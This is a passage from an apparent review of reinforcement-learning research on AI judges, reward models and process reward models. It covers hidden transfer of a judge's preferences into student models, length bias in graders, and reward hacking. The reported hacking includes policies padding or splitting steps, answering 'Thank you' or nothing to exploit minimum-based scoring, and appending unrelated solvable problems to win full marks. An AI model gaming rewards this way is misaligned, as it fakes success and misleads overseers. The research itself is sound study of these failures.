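Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had already found signs of this outside reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of it, prompted to love a certain animal, supplied the preference labels. Models trained on these labels shifted towards that animal, while models trained on the reversed labels shifted away from it. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. However, the researchers produced the labels by subtracting a neutral judge's scores from those of the prompted copy, which isolates the preference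 in a way that ordinary training doesn't.

Kim and Choi dropped the subtraction and used standard GRPO. The policies they trained, which they call students, were a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge was a copy of the student's original model, given a favourite animal by a prompt ("You love sloths") or by fine-tuning. The student wrote a list of either numbers such as 3.47 or invented words, and the rules excluded the animals' names. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to this list, rather than a written grade.

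In each experiment, Kim and Choi trained two copies of a student from the same weights and on the same prompts, but with different judges. For example, one judge favoured sloths and the other favoured lemurs. After 80 training steps, they measured how much each copy's preference for "sloth" over "lemur" had changed, as a difference in log-probability on 40 test items. They call half the gap between the two changes S.

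One of the Llama experiments with numbers shows why the second copy matters. On average over eight pairs, the preference for sloths fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. Both copies drifted towards lemurs for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite, but the sloth judge reduced the drift in its copy, so S was +0.09. Without the second copy, the sloth judge would seem to have pushed the student away from sloths. Drift of this kind also occurs outside the animal experiments. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses a report that even random rewards raised the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, and researchers disagree about why.

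Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which made 48 combinations. They excluded two because the student broke the writing rules too often. Each of the other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs. They found transfer in 17 at a false discovery rate of 5 percent, and an 18th narrowly missed that threshold. In all 18, the student moved towards the judge's animal. In six of the 17, the student wrote only numbers. A stricter correction, which allows for dependence between the combinations, leaves 10 of the 17.

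The effects were small. In a typical case, S was about 0.035, so the relative likelihood of the two names differed between the copies by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. If the two names were the only options and one copy gave each 50 percent, the other would give the judge's animal 51.7 percent. Across the 18 combinations, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18.

### The four stages of transfer

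A list of numbers can change a student model's view of sloths only if four conditions hold in sequence. Kim and Choi call them emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

Emission means that the judge's favourite animal affects its scores. To test for it, the researchers had the sloth judge and the lemur judge score the same lists. The two disagreed more than two versions of the same judge did in 45 of the 46 combinations. With invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal prompt made the judge favour larger or smaller values. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of these number preferences in place, so they came mainly from having the animal's name in the prompt.

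Absorption concerns the student, whose weights produce both its lists and its answers about animals. An update that makes a list more likely therefore also shifts the student's animal preference slightly, in one direction or the other. Absorption is the correlation, across lists, between how much more the sloth judge favours a list than the lemur judge does and how far reinforcing that list would move the student towards sloths. When Llama wrote numbers for a judge prompted to love elephants or tigers, absorption was −0.42, and the students, if anything, moved away from their judge's animal. Averaged over several versions of each judge, absorption predicted transfer moderately well, with a correlation of 0.49, but the highest absorption, +0.42, came with almost no transfer.

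Transfer is the shift that accumulates over the 80 steps. It's hard to predict for any single run because the student's lists change as it learns, and a list that would have pushed the student one way at the start may later push it the other way.

Behaviour means that the shift appears in the student's answers, which usually did not happen. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations, and the frequency of the chosen animal changed in two of them, by less than one percentage point. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A student may assign a higher probability to "sloth" inside a fixed sentence without becoming more likely to start an answer with "Sloth".

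The researchers then removed the suspected cause, the difference between the two judges. Both judges scored every list, and the researchers split each score into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed. When both copies trained on the shared part alone, S fell from +0.07 to −0.03 in one combination and from +0.09 to zero in another. The students' policies moved about as far from their starting points as before, so weaker training didn't explain the lost transfer. However, doubling the difference between the judges didn't clearly increase S, so how the effect grows with the size of the bias remains an open question.

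The removed part made up only a few percent of the variation in reward. Kim and Choi also replaced the scores in each group with fixed values assigned by rank and found no detectable change in transfer. The ranking alone was enough to transfer the preference, so rounding or rescaling a grader's scores may not block it.

Changing the model behind the judge had a larger effect. When Qwen scored Llama's lists or Llama scored Qwen's, the judges still showed their animal preferences, but none of the 46 combinations met the criterion for transfer. Nor did any of the 16 attempts with 8-billion-parameter judges, including judges from the student's own family. These judges favoured different lists, and those lists didn't consistently push the student towards the judge's animal. This hidden route therefore seems to depend on a close match between grader and policy, which is separate from a judge's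 preference for text that resembles its own.

### From animals to rudeness

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with a judge prompted to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. After 80 steps, transfer was established in six of the 12 combinations, each tested with 40 pairs of runs. In four of the six, the student had moved towards the judge's disposition, and in the other two it had moved away.

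The clearest case was a Qwen student that wrote invented words for a judge that favored harshness. It became more likely than its twin to describe itself as harsh. In three combinations, all with Qwen, the student's more likely answer on forced-choice questions also shifted in the judge's direction, by at most one percentage point. These tests measured how the student described its own manner, not whether its replies to users became ruder.

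### From planted biases to natural ones

Experiments with planted biases show that a preference of known size is enough to change a policy, but the experimenters choose that size. CHERRL gives every answer that has the feature a bonus worth half the rubric scale. The smallest bonus that Wang and colleagues tried, 0.3 points, still produced both of the habits they tested it on. The preferences in Kim and Choi's experiment were far smaller, and so were their effects. Most natural biases probably fall between the two, in a range that neither experiment tested.

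Biases that nobody planted also occur together. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports training policies against a small, unaltered Qwen judge. The policies wrote overlong replies, asked needless questions, reaffirmed details of the conversation and repeated earlier turns word for word. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared.

Some natural errors have no marker that a second judge could look for. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on school mathematics with judges that read each solution but didn't have the correct answer. The share of the smaller trained model's answers that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. The accepted errors were often fluent solutions with one wrong step. In one, every line was right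 except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The larger trained model gained about 5 percentage points when a program rewarded correct answers but made no clear gain under any judge, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress under them. The smaller model didn't clearly improve even with correct rewards.

Chance also affects the results. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma model five times with itself as the judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no gain in correct answers, and in the other two it didn't rise. Each date in the CHERRL table comes from a single run, so small differences between dates mean little. Kim and Choi's repeated pairs are much better at ruling out chance.

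Lyu and colleagues planted habits in the policy instead of the judge. In four further runs, they also blocked one exploitable pattern by rule. When they blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited first, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different pattern. An experiment that plants a single bias can't reveal this replacement because it gives the policy only one bias to exploit.

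## Do graders that prefer longer answers make models write longer reasoning?

Many AI graders favour long answers even when nobody deliberately gave them that preference. The preference is difficult to measure because longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs, so a grader that scores them higher may be rewarding the extra content or only the extra words.

### Padding or completeness?

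Sadman Kabir Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, used two sets of answer pairs to separate the two explanations. (The training study by Liu, Harrington and colleagues is a different paper with the same main title.) In 50 expansion pairs, a model stretched an answer of about 64 words to about 178 by adding elaboration but no new facts, so a fair judge should declare a tie. In 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut an answer of about 485 words to about 182, so the longer version is more complete. A judge biased toward length will choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that judges content will choose it only in the truncation pairs.

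The expansion bias in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Expansion bias, plain prompt | Expansion bias, step-by-step prompt | Expansion bias, combined prompt | Correct on truncation pairs, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
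| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges recognized real completeness. With a plain prompt, the Llama judge and both Gemini judges also preferred padding, by +0.24 to +0.44. A bias of +0.44 means the longer answer won 22 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one did. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs, which could be chance in a sample this small. In 16 of the expansion pairs, the intended expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik counted whichever answer was actually longer, so the longer answer wasn't always the padded one.

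The two middle columns matter more for training. The step-by-step prompt asks the judge to analyse both answers before giving a verdict. The combined prompt adds a five-item rubric and shows the pair in both orders, with a tie if the two verdicts disagree. With the combined prompt, all five judges preferred the longer answer, including the two that hadn't before. The rubric includes completeness and depth of reasoning, and padding can make an answer seem to have both. But GPT-4o changed almost as much when asked only to reason step by step, so the rubric can't fully explain the shift.

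This seems to conflict with Jayarao and colleagues' finding that a small Qwen judge gave steadier verdicts when it wrote out its reasoning first. In their test, though, the padded answer was the worse one. Writing out its reasoning may help a judge find a real difference in quality, but lead it to favour the more elaborate answer when the answers are equally good. Nobody has tested this explanation. Training with rubrics uses prompts that resemble Soumik's combined prompt more than the plain one, so a judge that looks neutral in a simple test may not be neutral as a grader.

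Reward models vary even more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on school mathematics. Each question came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a wordier correct one of about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose correctly when it was verbose. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

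### One model, one rubric, different judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of how the judge affects the length of a policy's answers. They did five training runs that differed only in the judge. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model for 100 steps, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer and no drift penalty.

On the medical test HealthBench, which GPT-4o mini graded, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini as its judge scored highest of the five (0.339), followed by the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.338). When Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash grade the same answers, the first policy's score dropped to 0.308 and the second's only to 0.332. Part of the first policy's original score therefore reflected how GPT-4o mini grades. The differences in science were less robust. When the researchers averaged accuracy on GPQA Diamond over ten orderings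 of the answer options, the five policies scored between 36.1 and 38.4 percent, compared with 37.0 percent before training.

The differences in length were much larger. Liu and colleagues measured these differences for four of the judges on 1,000 medical questions, with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters. The last column gives the score on the full set of 3,931 questions, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

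| Training judge | Mean length in characters | Answers reaching the cap | Score with the short cap | Score with the long cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 | 0.322 |
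| GPT-4o mini with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 | – |
| GPT-4o mini with LoRA | 1,629 | 1.4% | 0.295 | – |

Answers grew under all four judges, to between 1.9 and 2.9 times their original length, and the longest might have grown further without the cap. The paper reports no repeated medical runs, so the order of two judges ranked next to each other could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain why 16 percent of answers reached the cap under one judge and 97 percent under another. The runs differed only in the judge, so the choice of judge changed how much the model wrote.

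The cap also distorts the scores. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge did worse than the untrained model when the short cap cut off its answers, and clearly better when the long cap let it finish. Gemini's policy, which wrote the least, came second among the four with the short cap and last with the long one. The ranking of training judges can therefore depend on the cap.

Two changes to the training kept answers short under GPT-4o mini. A length penalty held them to 1,815 characters and gave a slightly higher score than training without it, 0.314 against 0.296. However, this comparison favors the shorter answers, because the length cap cut off 43 percent of the answers trained without the penalty. The second change, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It kept length almost exactly where it had been before training. (The paper's text gives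 different averages for the runs with and without LoRA, 1,058 and 2,930 characters, but the contrast is similar.) With LoRA, training under DeepSeek or a pair of judges also ended at 0.295, so LoRA probably kept answers short by limiting how much the model could change in any direction.

This experiment doesn't quite show that a preference for length caused the growth. The judges also differ in strictness, in knowledge and in how they read a rubric, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how each responded to padding. Tests of padding don't predict the order of answer lengths either. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured padding more than GPT-4o did under every prompt, yet the policy trained here with a smaller version of that Gemini model as judge wrote the shortest answers, and the one trained with a smaller version of GPT-4o wrote more. Smaller versions can differ from the larger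 models, and the tasks differ too, but the mismatch is a reason not to infer the length of a policy's answers from its judge's score on padded pairs.

### How a checklist rewards length

All the judges in that experiment used rubrics, and a rubric can favour long answers even when the judge applies it perfectly. Suppose a rubric has ten items worth 0.1 points each. Nine ask for particular content and one asks that the answer contain no errors. Adding a paragraph has a 40 percent chance of satisfying one more content item and a 20 percent chance of introducing a first error. On average, the paragraph gains 0.04 points and loses 0.02, so adding it raises the expected score. If the answer already contains an error, the paragraph gains the full 0.04 no matter how many more errors it adds. Length then covaries with the reward, as the formula for the best policy requires, even though the judge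 has no preference for long text.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that real rubrics are about this lopsided. In the 12,956 rubric items they sorted from 500 medical prompts, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6 percent rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false statement.

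They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on such rubrics, with gpt-oss-120b reading the whole rubric at once and judging each item. During training, the weighted share of items the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for items that reward including something, and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for items that reward avoiding something. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

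Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the answers from before and after training. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model gained and lost:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
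|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges had instructions to score an answer with many items and several mistakes below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This may explain some of their preference for the untrained model. On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

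Mahmoud and colleagues also followed each prompt through training. Answers that satisfied more of the items that reward inclusion tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while satisfying the items that reward avoidance was unrelated to length. Answers that satisfied more inclusion items also contained more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of inclusion items satisfied. The longer answers seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they made more claims.

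Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same judge, one on rubrics like these and one on rubrics that put far more weight on avoiding errors, and compare how long their answers become. The paper lists this kind of reweighting as a next step.

### The same two judges in the opposite order

Mahmoud and colleagues did vary the judge, replacing gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o mini in a second pair of runs and keeping everything else unchanged. Under GPT-4o mini, medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length and science answers to 2.4 times. Under gpt-oss-120b, medical answers grew to 2.8 times and science answers to 1.6 times.

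In this setting, GPT-4o mini was the less accurate judge. Before training, it agreed with the three leading models used as references on 83 percent of medical rubric items, compared with 92 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Among medical items that GPT-4o mini judged the policy to have newly satisfied, the share that all three reference models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent as training went on, while under gpt-oss-120b it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common mistake was giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement, followed by accepting text on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. If mentioning a topic is enough for credit, a policy can gain points by mentioning many topics. That would explain why the more lenient judge produced longer answers, though the study didn't test this.

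But Liu and colleagues found the reverse: the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge wrote the longest medical answers, and the one trained with GPT-4o mini wrote less. Both studies used Qwen policies, rubrics and GRPO. One important difference is that Liu and colleagues asked the judge for one overall rating without an explanation, while Mahmoud and colleagues asked for an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on every item, so their reward was based on a count of items rather than a general impression. The rubrics, policies and length limits also differed, and none of these runs has a published repeat, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a judge's effect on length depends on its instructions, the rubric and the policy, so developers can't simply look it up before training.

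### Growth that needs no preference for length

A reward model that penalizes verbosity can still train a model to write too much. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on everyday instructions with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Fein and colleagues had tested three models from this family, part of a newer generation that tended to penalize verbosity on school mathematics. During training, the answers quickly exceeded the benchmarks' length limits, and a length penalty did not fully stabilize the run. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, the score fell from 71.0 to 25.8 without the penalty and was 71.4 with it.

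The two results can both be right. A reward model may treat extra text differently in a worked sum, which has a natural end, than in a response to an open request, which can always take another example or caveat. Fein and colleagues also lengthened finished answers, so they measured the effect of extra words on fixed content. A policy's content also varies, so if its longer answers happen to be more helpful, length will rise with the score even if the reward model would score a shorter version of each one higher.

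GRPO adds a length bias of its own. In the original version, the training program divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that rollout. If two poor answers each have an advantage of −0.5, each token receives −0.001 in a 500-token answer but only −0.00025 in a 2,000-token answer, so training discourages each token of the longer answer a quarter as strongly. Among good answers, the tokens of the shortest ones get the strongest encouragement. Failed answers therefore tend to grow longer and successful ones shorter.

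The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if length is unrelated to the score, these two tendencies roughly cancel and the average length need not change. But dividing by length weakens the correction of long, bad answers. Even if a judge penalizes padding, the penalty per token is smaller for a padded answer than for an equally poor short one. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, doesn't divide by length either. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens across rollouts, so every token counts equally. The runs within each of the two rubric experiments used the same rule, so the rule can't by itself explain differences between judges in those runs. It could explain some of the growth that the runs have in common.

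Reasoning traces also grow when no AI grader is involved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces lengthened steadily under rewards computed by fixed rules. In *QUBRIC*, a model trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards and no length penalty wrote traces averaging 62,000 characters. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives, 66 percent of its outputs were cut off at the length limit. Its average score on MuSR and two tests of legal and moral reasoning was 52.0, down from 56.4 before this training. With a length penalty, the average was 56.1.

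A long trace is weak evidence of a biased grader, because a reward given only for verifiably correct results will also lengthen traces if working longer makes a correct result more likely. To measure how much an AI grader contributes, an experiment would have to train the same reasoning model on the same problems under graders that differ only in how they respond to length, and then compare the traces. The experiments with different judges measured responses rather than traces. The closest evidence about traces comes from Bhaskar and colleagues, whose Llama model wrote longer traces while a reward model scored only its answers, but they did not compare it with a model trained under a grader indifferent to length. A process reward model can also encourage a model to write more steps.

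### Is longer reasoning more accurate?

In raw data, a model's longer attempts at a problem are often its wrong ones, which suggests that a grader that encourages longer traces does not also improve answers. But models also write more when they are struggling, so the length may result from the difficulty of the problem rather than cause the error.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed much of this confusion by comparing traces that follow the same plan. They had 25 models answer each problem many times and picked pairs in which one trace was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. An LLM judge read the traces with the numbers hidden and had to confirm that both took the same approach. The model wrote both traces itself, so no rewriting could affect the result.

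On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, length then made almost no difference to accuracy for most reasoning models. Across 13 models trained independently by other developers, the longer trace was correct 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter one. For five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, it was correct 1.9 points more often. Models that aren't trained to reason at length showed no clear effect on this test. On easier school problems, some of them were more accurate in their longer traces, including one Mistral model whose longer trace was correct 7.9 points more often. When Wang and Reid repeated the check of the plans with Claude Opus 4.8, the difference stayed near zero for the independent reasoning models and rose to 3.2 points for the DeepSeek family.

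They also had a model label the extra passages in each longer trace, without seeing which answers were correct. Passages that only elaborated or repeated earlier points were no more common when the longer trace won than when it lost. Checking was more common when the longer trace won, both in the DeepSeek family and in the independent reasoning models. In the DeepSeek family, substituting a result back into the problem to test it was also more common in the winning traces.

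To control the wording more closely, Wang and Reid ran a second experiment in which four models each rewrote their own reasoning traces in a concise and a verbose form, keeping the calculations the same. One of the four, Qwen3-32B, also rewrote the other models' traces. Each model then read the rewritten versions of its traces with the numbers hidden and had to complete the answer. The verbose form typically helped by 1 to 4 percentage points, though many individual results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In a related test, padding the concise trace to the length of the verbose one with fluent but irrelevant text brought little or no benefit. On questions that require common-sense reasoning, wordier traces lowered accuracy in two of four model families.

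This experiment also measured how a judge responds to long reasoning rather than long final answers. The judge had to decide whether each rewritten trace preserved the original reasoning, and it accepted verbose versions more often than concise ones, by 2 to 34 percentage points depending on the test. A more mechanical check, based partly on the structure of the calculations, accepted verbose versions 18 to 32 points less often than concise ones on arithmetic problems. We can't be confident that either tendency is an error, because there is no reliable record of which rewrites were faithful, and some concise versions may have left out a step. But if a judge with the same tendency supplied the reward and could read the traces, verbose reasoning would have an advantage.

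The value of such an advantage would depend on what the policy wrote to earn it. Checking a result may make the answer slightly more reliable, while restating the previous line takes time and doesn't change accuracy. A trace can also get longer because the model abandons one plan and tries another, but the comparison of traces that share a plan doesn't measure any benefit from switching plans.

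## What changes when every reasoning step is graded?

A process reward model scores each step, so it can locate an error instead of only grading the result. The training program then combines the step scores into an update, and the rule it uses can favour a particular form of reasoning even if every score is accurate. The policy also controls what counts as a step, because training programs usually split a solution at blank lines or tags that the policy writes. The policy can therefore split or merge steps without changing the argument.

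### Four rules for the same scores

Suppose each step is scored from 0 to 1. If the scores are summed, ten steps at 0.8 total 8 and five steps at 0.9 total 4.5, so the longer solution scores higher even though each of its steps is worse. It scores lower under a mean, but padding can still help. A five-step solution with four steps at 0.9 and a faulty one at 0.1 has a mean of 0.74. Adding ten steps that state the obvious, at 0.95 each, raises the mean to 0.88 without correcting the fault. Padding doesn't help under a minimum, because the faulty step keeps the score at 0.1. If the scores are multiplied, each padded step slightly lowers the result.

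| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| The same, with ten more steps at 0.95 | 13.2 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| One step at 0.9 and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The last row shows a different shortcut. Extra steps can never raise the minimum or product of the step scores, so the safest strategy is to stop before making a mistake. The product also penalizes long solutions that are entirely correct, since twenty steps scored at 0.95 each multiply to only 0.36. Under a minimum, a wrong turn lowers the score even if the model later corrects it.

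### More steps for a better average

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a grader that checks each step in writing, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. One version of the reward was

0.4 × share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × final verdict.

The reward and the number of reasoning steps rose together. At training step 80, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 reasoning steps. At training step 270, it took 39 to reach the same correct answer, including nine for a conversion that had previously taken two.

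Splitting steps this way raises the reward only slightly, by about 0.01 when a solution goes from 19 steps to 39 and the grader marks one as wrong. But when all 16 rollouts for a problem receive the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of steps marked correct, and GRPO magnifies those differences by dividing by the standard deviation. This probably explains why such a small incentive had a visible effect.

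Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using the grader, and this one gave the lowest accuracy. Using only the final verdict gave an average of 41.1 percent on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition, compared with 38.0 percent for verifiable rewards. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gap of this size is uncertain. The best result, 44.0 percent, came from updating a step only when its mark agrees with the reward for the whole solution. For example, in a solution with an above-average reward, this rule reinforces the steps marked correct and does not update the others.

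Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, this rule also made solutions grow longer throughout training. This happened partly because the grader had trouble grading long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the rule had almost nothing to filter out.

### Adding up the scores

*DeepSeekMath* values each reasoning step by adding its score to the scores of all later steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a real nine-step rollout, in which three steps planned the solution and six carried it out. The grader, which can give negative scores, rated the planning highly and found errors in the working. Before any baseline or drift penalty, the sum was +2.54 for the first planning step and −1.07 for the first wrong step. An update on these values makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and policies trained this way learned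 to describe an approach without carrying it out.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with an approximate minimum. Their program multiplies each score by a weight proportional to exp(−score/0.1) and then adds up the results as before. In the five-step example above, the faulty step would receive 99.9 percent of the weight. In the nine-step rollout, every step now had a negative value, and the first wrong step had the lowest, at −0.32. (For this illustration, the researchers used a softer weighting than in training.)

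They trained the same Qwen mathematics model as Rahman and colleagues on about 8,000 competition problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five tests was around 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the model averaged 48.3 percent, the same as with verifiable rewards. (The paper reports 49.3, but its five scores average 48.3.) Training with the minimum also needed only about 30 percent as many steps as training with verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

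The improvement didn't last. At step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the combined step score kept rising. The accuracy of the best saved version doesn't reflect that later drop.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) also added up later step scores when training this Qwen model. With two existing kinds of process reward model, the reward rose quickly, accuracy fell, and the answers became long and repetitive. One answer began a normal solution to a problem about an arithmetic sequence, then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms" until only fragments of the phrase remained. Because the scores are summed, each repeated line raises the total reward, but only if the grader gives it a positive score even though it contributes nothing.

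Replacing the sum with a minimum doesn't rule out repetition. Cheng and colleagues trained a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with their minimum rule, doubled the weight of the step scores, and added verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive answers began to pass the final-result check, and training collapsed at step 365. Withholding the reward from such answers helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector didn't catch.

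### Shrinking to a single step

Rahman and colleagues found that when each step's score was divided by the number of steps in the solution, the policy learned to put everything into one step, the opposite of step inflation. The next calculation undoes the protection against padding that this division seems to offer.

Suppose two rollouts are correct at every step, but one is written as a single step and the other as ten. The single step receives 1 point and each of the ten receives 0.1. The training program then subtracts the average over all eleven steps, 0.18, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.26, which gives +3.2 for the single step and about −0.3 for each of the ten. It also adds the values of later steps to each step's own, so the ten-step solution starts at −3.2 even though the grader has made no mistake. These values make up only a fifth of the final advantage, but the rest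 depends on the verdict, which is the same for both solutions.

Cheng and colleagues ran into a similar problem with an early version of their method. For each step in a solution, it subtracted the average step score of the other rollouts, so if two solutions had the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. The policy ended up writing one extremely long step, which defeats the purpose of grading step by step. They fixed this by subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on how many steps follow.

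That correction didn't remove the advantage of saying very little. Some of their policies eventually answered mathematics problems with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The grader scores each step without access to any later steps. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, and if it is the only step, its score is also the minimum across the response's steps.

### One rule, different graders

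In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) kept the minimum rule but changed the grader. They trained two graders from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same solutions. One learned from human labels for each step. The other learned without human labels, using the probabilities that the original Qwen model assigned to different locations for the first error. The researchers then trained three policies with each grader, repeating every run with three random seeds. A full run took 532 training steps.

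| Policy | Grader with human labels | Grader without human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty or very short answers from about step 30 | A single correct opening step from about step 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 steps | No sign of reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred steps | No sign of reward hacking |

Under the grader without human labels, Qwen2.5-7B would begin a sensible solution and stop. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, for instance, it explained that the absolute value leads to two cases, wrote down both equations and ended there. The grader scored this 0.99, which is reasonable for the step but not when that step is the whole answer.

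The two mathematics models scored higher with the unsupervised grader than with verifiable rewards. The smaller one averaged 47.3 percent on three tests, compared with 43.2 percent with verifiable rewards and 45.8 percent with the human-labelled grader at the last checkpoint before the collapse. The larger one averaged 54.3 percent, compared with 52.6 percent with verifiable rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their unsupervised grader may be worse at locating errors than the best supervised ones, so, as with LLM judges, a grader's skill at finding errors doesn't reliably predict how well it trains models.

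The two graders differed both in their labels and in how they learned from them. To separate these effects, the researchers had the unsupervised grader label the solutions, then trained a third grader on those labels using the same method as for the human labels. With the third grader, Qwen2.5-7B no longer gave empty answers and instead wrote a full solution, including checks, as one long step. The labels therefore seem to determine what form the failure takes, although the experiment doesn't explain which feature of the human labels led to high grades for empty answers. The minimum rule allows all three failures because each gives the grader as few steps as possible to mark down.

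*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that process reward models respond to fluent reasoning more reliably than to sound logic. Rewording a solution or changing its verbosity barely changed its score, so these graders appear to favor length less than many graders of whole answers do. But scores often stayed high when the logic was no longer valid. Policies trained only on these scores earned high rewards while solving few problems. One grader encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and another encouraged short answers that avoided errors by saying little of substance.

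Some of that contrast may come from how Tiwari and colleagues turned step scores into rewards, not only from the graders. They used the last step's score with the first grader and the lowest step score with the second, and using the lowest score already favours short answers.

In another experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the reward was the grader's final verdict, with no rule for combining steps, and the grader's mistakes alone were enough to ruin training. The policy answered a question about walking speed incorrectly, then added an unrelated matrix problem that it could solve, and the grader gave it full marks. With the two versions of the grader that check individual reasoning steps, rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell almost to zero. The remedy was a strict format that allows one final answer and nothing after it.

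### Linking step scores to the final answer

Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the way the grader learns it. Their grader estimates h, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at a step, given that it was right up to that point. The reward for the step is

log(1 − h).

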